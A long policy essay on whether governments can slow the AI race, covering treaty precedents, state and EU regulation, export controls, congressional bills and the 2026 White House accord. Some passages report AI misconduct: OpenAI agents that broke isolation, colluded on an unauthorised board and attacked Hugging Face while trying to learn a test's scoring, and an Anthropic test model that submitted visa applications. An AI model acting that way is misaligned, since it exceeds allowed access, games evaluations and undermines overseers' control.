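A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so members of an agreement could penalize countries that stay out by refusing to sell them chips, as the ozone treaty's members refused to sell CFCs to outsiders. This would put pressure on most countries, but less on China, because the United States already denies China its best chips and China is building its own supply. The United States would be even harder to pressure.

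Like Japan in 1921, China might accept a fixed second place if it expects to lose a long race, in this case for computing power. But Japan accepted its lower limit for only about a decade. Washington would also have to believe that the limit preserved the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy suggests that China may really aim to slow everyone else down while it catches up.

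The terms for leaving an agreement therefore matter. Finke reviewed eight sets of agreements and found that none included a condition for ending once it had achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit on computing power, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so the other countries would have time to respond. This notice period is much shorter than the two years in the naval treaty, but it would still use up more than half of the American lead.

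Opponents of AI arms control conclude from this history that states should talk but sign nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes this position, and R Street Institute recommends a hotline and voluntary norms. Their best evidence is the Soviet germ weapons programme, because the countries that obeyed the ban did not know the Soviet Union was breaking it. That is an argument against limits nobody can check, and it is much weaker against a limit on large data centres, which would be easier to check.

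*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, presents the earlier agreements as proof that countries have done similar things "to some extent". That is fair, but no case in the table was a lasting agreement to limit a technology with very high military value and no obvious substitute, as the treaty would be. Wan and colleagues suggest that willing countries start without the great powers, as 111 countries did when they signed a ban on cluster bombs. For military AI, this might make some weapons disreputable, but it would not slow the race between the two leading countries, neither of which signed the cluster bomb ban.

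On this evidence, a narrow agreement is more likely than a broad one. Daley describes one in which the United States and China would each declare every very large training run and let the other monitor it, with no limit on the number of runs. Each would get warning of what the other was building and give up little in return. Like the test ban, the agreement would cover only what each side can check, and the dangerous work could continue, as the arms race did after 1963.

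## Whether strict rules in one place are undercut or copied

A state or country can regulate AI without waiting for a treaty, but the result depends partly on what other governments do. In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules to attract companies, and a strict government has to loosen its own or lose its industry. In the California effect, which the political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995), companies follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere they operate, which makes it easy for other governments to adopt the same rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's version the Brussels effect.

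### Credit cards and cars

American states' caps on credit card interest went through a race to the bottom. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate its home state allowed. New York capped rates, and Citibank was losing money on its cards there. South Dakota abolished its cap, and Citibank moved its card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware soon abolished its cap to attract other banks.

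More than a dozen other states adopted California's strict limits on car exhaust. Federal law had let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country because of the smog in Los Angeles, and Congress later let other states adopt them. Carmakers could not avoid the limits by moving their factories, because the limits applied to new cars sold in California.

A company can escape a rule more easily if the rule depends on where the company is than if it depends on where its customers are. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford adds that for companies to follow one market's strict rules everywhere, that market must be too large to give up, and its government must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them. It must also be difficult or expensive to make separate versions of a product for different markets. Otherwise a company can obey the strict rule in one market and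 ignore it in the rest.

A company that could move may still stay if compliance is cheap. The economist Adam Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the American research in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995) and found little evidence that environmental rules had done much harm to competitiveness.

An invented example shows how the outcome depends on the kind of rule. An AI company earns $2 billion a year in a strict market and much more elsewhere. The yearly costs below are in millions of dollars:

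| Rule | Complying in the strict market | Extra cost of complying everywhere | Extra cost of a separate version | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models and publish the results | 10 | 0 | 50 | Comply everywhere |
| Wait six months before release | 500 | 3,000 | 50 | Release late in that market only |
| Offer only less capable models | 500 | 6,000 | 1,000 | Build a weaker model for that market |

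One set of tests covers a model wherever the company sells it, so testing spreads to other markets. The waiting period and the capability limit affect only the strict market. If that market were worth only $1 billion, the company would leave it rather than spend $1.5 billion on a weaker model.

A government can try to close this gap by refusing products from companies that break its rules elsewhere. California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, even on farms in other states, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. A government could likewise shut out any company that trained a model above some limit anywhere. But in the example, complying everywhere would cost the company $6.5 billion and leaving the market would cost it $2 billion, so it would leave.

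### What applies under Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act meets Bradford's main condition, because it covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
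| Bans on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Since 2 December 2026, after a delay |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control | From 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
| Duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products | From 2 August 2028, a year late |

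The act's duties for general-purpose models matter most for the AI race. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but the act doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification package in force since July 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, negotiators wanted standards and support measures in place first. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, adding that standards are meant to turn the legal requirements into practical procedures. The standards were late, but in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, had also asked for a two-year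 pause to protect Europe's competitiveness.

The EU's postponement looks more like ordinary delay, with some competitive pressure behind it, than a simple race to the bottom. In such a race, the EU would have had little reason to add new bans or, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, to give its AI Office a larger role in enforcement. It also kept the duties on frontier developers, although they are the companies most directly in the race. A second postponement after the standards were ready would suggest that competitive pressure was the main cause.

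There is some evidence of a Brussels effect. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. South Korea's AI law, which also has special duties for high-impact uses, took effect in January 2026. But Meta refused to sign the code, and had withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A company can withhold an online service from one country far more easily than a carmaker can run two production lines.

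The philosopher Risse describes a "Brussels paradox" in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, in which the EU regulates systems it mostly does not build. Bradford could reply that California was able to control the exhaust of cars built in Detroit because Californians bought them. That reply is good for products Europeans use but much weaker for AI that stays inside the laboratory, because an American company can train a model, use it to speed up its own research and never offer it to anyone in Europe.

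### How California's law spread

California passed its current law after a stricter bill failed. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers out of the state, which is the usual warning in a race to the bottom. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025).

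SB 53 applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

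The law requires a developer to follow its own plan but lets it choose most of what the plan contains. The developer can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by violating its own commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

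New York and Illinois then adopted laws similar to California's but stricter in some ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law give them 72 hours. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the other two states can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois also became the first state to require annual independent audits, although these don't begin until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models in those states and nationwide.

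Strict rules in one place are sometimes copied elsewhere, a pattern called the California effect, but among AI rules only disclosure and auditing requirements have spread. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to deploy models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act closer to California's law. New York and California had both come close to limiting what companies could release, but they adopted weaker laws.

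Even SB 53's disclosure duties have gaps. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan wrote, the law's definition of a frontier model would seem to exclude them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks at a tenth of that threshold, 10²⁵ operations. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to the state's definition.

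SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if somebody dies or is hurt, a catastrophic risk comes about, or the model deceives the developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of these incidents may not have met the law's definition.

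The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older and broader grounds than AI safety law. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost only $400,000 in total. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more, and would come closer to limiting development than anything in SB 53.

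Companies don't always accept disclosure either. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers reveal what data they trained on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, which probably made it more acceptable to them.

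### Washington's attempts to override the states

The California effect lasts only as long as the federal government allows it. Congress and President Trump revoked California's permission for its electric vehicle rules in June 2025. The administration has also tried several times to override state AI laws, a practice called preemption.

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, attached to a budget bill. Its supporters cut it to five years, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December lawmakers also left federal preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some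 federal broadband money. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) justified this by citing the need for American dominance in AI and the burden that 50 sets of rules would place on start-ups.

Colorado's law was the most exposed. Much like the EU's rules for high-risk uses, it required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets jobs, mortgages and university places. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that success in "the AI race" depended on removing such barriers. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

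Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that, as of the end of November, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission had only proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's original one where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

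The Democrats' victory in November made a broad federal override of state laws less likely, and the leading bipartisan bill is changing in the states' favour. An earlier draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its preemption. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws. Amodei also prefers a floor to a ceiling, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

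In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects Trump's veto power to favour light regulation. The veto could also result in no federal law, which would leave the state laws in force unless a court struck them down.

### Why China regulates its own chatbots

China is in the same race and has regulated its companies' AI services more strictly than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms to offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the registration for generative AI. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

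This counts against the claim that a racing state never slows its own companies. But Risse points out that China subordinates its digital laws to national security and social stability, which in practice means party control. A chatbot that criticises the party threatens it whether or not China wins the race, so the government has its own reason to check services before release.

The rules also put few limits on development. They exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The government also softened the rules after an April 2023 draft, which required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The rules did not stop Moonshot from releasing a model close to the American frontier in 2026.

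### Chips for a rival

The United States has adopted one set of strict, binding controls on advanced AI during the race, but they restrict what China can buy. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, much as the company in the invented example built a weaker model.

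Other suppliers could have undercut the American controls on equipment by taking American companies' customers. But there were only a few such suppliers, mainly in the Netherlands and Japan, and both governments adopted their own controls in 2023 under American pressure. Chinese laboratories could still get around the controls on chips by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this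 access entirely.

The controls fit the structural view's account of rival states, since a government that wants to win has reason to slow its opponent and can do so without slowing its own laboratories. They fit its account of domestic politics less well. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, wants to sell to China, yet it took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the government restricted one of its chips. Nvidia has also won some of these disputes. Trump let sales of that chip resume a few months later, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful one in return for a quarter of the revenue.

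Defenders of the structural view can say that they meant only controls that slow the country adopting them. That is reasonable, but they should say in advance what would count against this narrower claim. Otherwise they could dismiss every new law by saying it didn't really slow anybody down. A fair counterexample would be a law that delayed a country's leading developers by at least three months while its rival remained free to continue. China's registration rules, which may delay some releases, and the White House's brief hold on two Anthropic models in June 2026 both fall well short of that.

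The controls could still make restraint easier. Governments that track chips and license data centres are learning to do much of what a mutual limit would require. If Moonshot's releases become less frequent, American companies will be able to spend more time on safety without losing their lead. But they may use that time to get further ahead instead. China may also see the controls as proof that Washington wants to win the race rather than slow it.

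### Disclosure and limits on development

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all required AI companies to disclose risks, report accidents and test their models despite the race to develop AI. China went further by checking services before release. None of these laws limits how capable a model domestic companies may train or how fast they may improve it.

How far a rule sets companies back against their rivals probably explains much of the difference. A safety report might take a few employees a few weeks, and every rival that sells in California has to write one too. A six-month limit on training would use up much of the American lead over Chinese companies, which would not be bound by it.

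But a government that was merely uncertain about the danger would also start with disclosure, because it would want the facts before restricting anyone. The same pattern therefore fits the no-impasse view. The two explanations can be told apart once the reports reveal a serious danger, because a government that was waiting for information should then act, while one held back by competition should ask for more reports. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of the safety incidents it reviews, so legislators will soon have more information than the companies' own announcements provide.

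## Whether alarm among developers and the public leads to binding AI law

The second half of 2026 was a good test of whether alarm leads to binding AI law. In July, OpenAI lost control of a large group of its AI agents. In September, the heads of several leading companies asked for AI development to slow down, and in October most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. By early December, Congress had still not passed a binding law on advanced AI.

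| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| Early August | The White House completes a voluntary framework for testing new models |
| By 14 September | Amodei has published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and other company heads support a slowdown |
| 13–15 September | President Trump and House Speaker Johnson reject calls for regulation |
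| 29 September | Senators say their talks are at a standstill, and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run |
| Early December | Two stricter bills join a revised FRONTIER Act, and the White House publishes deadlines for the accord |

### An attack without casualties

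The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of hacking skills. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

It was a weak focusing event, because it produced no victims like the children who died from sulfanilamide. OpenAI also knew more than the public, as the industry usually does. If California's complaint is right, the company had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents.

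The attack still gave legislators an argument for AI legislation. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. Other members had started work before the attack, and the FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page draft that was already circulating, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking ability.

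### The September warnings

In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks at about the time Amodei published his essay. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". House Democrats called a meeting to decide what to do, and Basu reported that Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

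Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

On 13 September Johnson said he would hold a vote if Congress had a solution, which is a case for waiting. On 15 September he said a moratorium would make the country lose its "edge to China". He was describing an impasse only if he would accept a moratorium that also bound China; otherwise, he disagreed with the people asking for one.

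Solender points out that the two parties cooperate most often in crises, and cites three laws from 2021 and 2022, on infrastructure, computer chips and guns. The first two mainly spent money, which is easier than restricting an industry. The gun law is a closer comparison for AI regulation. Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. Even then, it tightened background checks on buyers under 21 but banned no weapons.

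### What stands in the way in Congress

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill, and Congress overrode the veto within days. But Congress had passed a bill authorising military spending every year for about six decades. It has no such tradition of limiting AI, although sponsors of a limit could try to attach it to a defence bill. The threat of a veto also makes congressional leaders reluctant to spend time on a bill they expect Trump to reject.

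Committee rivalry is a smaller problem. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but the talks did not include Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Cantwell opposed a light-touch law and wanted independent testing.

Members also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, another bipartisan pair wanted Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns, and the FRONTIER Act gave the role to Commerce. Since committees oversee particular departments, this choice also affects which members will have power over AI. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, defended Commerce, saying its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it". The dispute may be fading, since all three leading bills in December gave the role to Commerce. Cantwell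 is also in line to chair the Commerce Committee from January.

Members are more deeply divided over what a law should say. Republican leaders wanted the industry to help write the rules, while many Democrats wanted the government to set them. They also disagreed about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which would have suspended state laws for three years, had three sponsors from each party. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, had not formally joined it by early December. In the Senate, Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated that there was no bipartisan agreement, and that his committee could not take up a bill before the election.

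Hashim and colleagues compared the three leading bills:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over releases | The commerce secretary can block one | Every advanced model needs approval | The government can block dangerous models |
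| Direct limits on pace | Yes | No | No |

SAFE goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to halt a model by emergency order, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

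The bill resembles what Amodei asked for in his November essay. His five principles for legislation were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The essay appeared days before the draft, so it probably didn't inspire the bill, but a leading developer and a bipartisan group of legislators now wanted similar controls.

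These proposals are much more specific than the calls for action in September, so alarm has helped meet one of the conditions that Kingdon thought necessary, a proposal ready to adopt. It has not yet produced the votes to pass one. SAFE is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

### What rivals may legally agree

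Companies that want to slow the AI race could try to agree to do so without Congress, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output as one of the clearest violations, and an agreement to train smaller models or release them later could look very much like one. Executives who violate the act can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

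A concern for safety may not be a defence against an antitrust charge. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

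Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its rival to stop competing on price. Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did the same was about safety, but a cautious lawyer might think it resembled Valassis's invitation.

Each company can still slow its own AI development. Companies can also share safety research and work on common safety standards, within limits, and they can lobby together for a law that would slow them all. The US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust liability since 1961.

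The president could also help American AI companies agree to slow down. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is unclear whether an AI slowdown would qualify. If it would, the main obstacle to an agreement between American companies is the president's opposition rather than antitrust law.

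### A promise with four layers

Trump offered the companies a different kind of agreement. On 29 September he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name he prefers for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

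1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

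The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is not law and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows for later legislation, and the signatories read it differently from some of Trump's advisers. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

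In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate slow reporting of incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

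The accord originally had no dates. In early December the White House published the first ones, which Stan sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

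The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December but have not promised to finish an audit by any date, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract. The deadlines also don't determine how much an auditor may see or publish. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, so it probably has little more to do to meet the deadline. The accord may change more at companies that had no such arrangement.

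The pledges might become slightly more than morally binding, because the FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, as it has done over privacy policies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force. But it is unclear whether breaking a promise to hire an auditor would count as deceiving consumers, and the FTC would sue only if the administration wanted to enforce the accord.

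### Whether the government already approves models

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If officials already decide which models companies may release, the country has some control over frontier AI, and the impasse is less complete than it seems.

Trump's June order set up a voluntary review of frontier AI models lasting up to 30 days and gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay in signing that draft to pushback from the industry, including from Sacks.

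Federal oversight seems stricter in practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the White House approved releases. In August the administration completed its testing framework, which covers closed American models with leading hacking abilities. The testing is voluntary, but executives said skipping it would be risky, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). OpenAI held back its latest tools while it waited for the framework.

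Companies have reason to be careful, because the White House used export-control law against two Anthropic models in June. The claim that the government approves models is therefore legally wrong but close to what a leading company would expect if it ignored the government's objections.

Informal approval is a poor substitute for a binding rule. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still raised the questions of which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally, and a new president could abandon the system immediately. American open models are exempt, even though nobody can recall one after its release.

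A review before release also comes too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company can use a powerful model for its own research without releasing it. SAFE would require testing before internal use as well.

Even so, the review is some evidence against the strongest form of the structural view. A president who called the danger a hoax and wanted to beat China still accepted delays to American models when he worried about hacking. The United States now has informal control over the release of a few models, but no comparable control over how fast companies develop them.

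### What the polls measure

Public opinion favours more caution. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, published by Our World in Data in November, found this pattern in all five surveys it compared.

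The wording of the polls limits what we can conclude. A person may say that AI is moving too fast because of a job, a nearby data centre or the risk of extinction, and each worry would need a different law. AP-NORC also asked about speed without mentioning the drawbacks of a slowdown, so someone who answered "too fast" might still oppose a six-month delay that helped Chinese companies. The Quinnipiac result groups people who are somewhat concerned with people who are far more worried.

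Politicians care more about how many votes an issue would change than about how many people share a view on it. In a hypothetical district, 100,000 people vote. Of these, 64,000 think AI is developing too fast, and 3% of them would switch candidates over it. Another 8,000 think it is developing too slowly, and 10% of them would switch because some work in the industry. The candidate who favours a slowdown gains 1,920 votes and loses 800, a net gain of 1,120. Each switched vote changes the gap between the candidates by two, so the gap moves by 2,240 votes, or about 2.2 percentage points. That would decide a close race, but most members of Congress win by much more.

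The effect also depends on whether the candidates disagree about regulation. In the New York primary that attracted the most AI money, the winner and the loser both supported it. Public concern about AI has therefore most clearly affected what politicians are willing to propose. Rogers, a Republican in a swing state, broke with Trump over slowing down, and the leading bills no longer override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. The poll may influence candidates for 2028, but it gives the current president less reason to sign a bill because he cannot run again.

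### Six weeks at Anthropic

While Congress was stuck, Anthropic acted alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

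The two to three days that the AI Futures Project expects the training delay to gain are only about 5–7% of the six weeks.

The 14-day wait could slow a company more in future, as AI takes over more of its research. If a new model would make research 25% faster, the company takes 14 days to do what would have taken 11.2 days with the model, so it loses 2.8 days. It loses 7 days if the model would double the speed of research, and 11.2 days if the model would make research five times as fast. A larger loss gives the company more reason to abandon the wait if its rivals have not adopted one.

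Critics can say that Anthropic gave up very little and can change its mind at any time. It may have needed the six-week delay for security work anyway. Defenders can reply that the delay shows other companies and legislators that such a measure is practical. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy it to keep up. He notes that the White House accord recommended outside evaluators after Anthropic had committed to them.

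That is encouraging, but a rival can admit evaluators without falling behind, so it is little reason to expect rivals to copy a delay. Stronger evidence would be another leading company postponing a training run for several weeks even though no accident had forced it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will delay selling shares to the public until it can make "confident safety decisions". Delaying the sale does not slow OpenAI's research, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

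### What 2027 could settle

Supporters of the structural view can point out that an attack, warnings from the leading companies and public worry led only to promises and a secret review. They would say that politicians allow safety measures that don't threaten the American lead.

Supporters of the contingent view can answer that it is too soon to judge. Congress took about eight months to act after the sulfanilamide deaths, and eight months after the Hugging Face attack would be March 2027. The bills are also stronger than they were in July. Defenders of the no-impasse view would say the government responded sensibly by examining the models most likely to help hackers and asking companies to hire auditors while it learned more about the other risks.

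What happens next could favour one view over the others:

| Outcome in 2027 | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Auditors find serious dangers, most members of Congress support a limit, and leaders or the president block it because of China | Structural |
| Congress passes a limit with penalties after another incident, a deal with China or a change of mind by the president | Contingent |
| Auditors with good access find little danger, and the sponsors of the strict bills lose interest | No-impasse |
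| Congress puts the accord's audits into law and does nothing more | None clearly |

A veto by Trump would be much better evidence of an impasse if he accepted the danger but refused to act before China did than if he still thought the danger was a hoax. A veto because he thought it was a hoax would be ordinary disagreement, although one person's disagreement can block a law for years.

A new law would count against the structural view only if it also slowed the leading American developers. A licensing system that approved every model within a week would not slow them, but a pacing rule under SAFE might.

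Early in the year, the auditors' contracts should show how much access the companies are willing to give, if they publish the terms. The task force is due to finish its first round of work on 12 February. If Trump's own officials recommend a binding law, he will find it harder to dismiss such a law as the work of his opponents.
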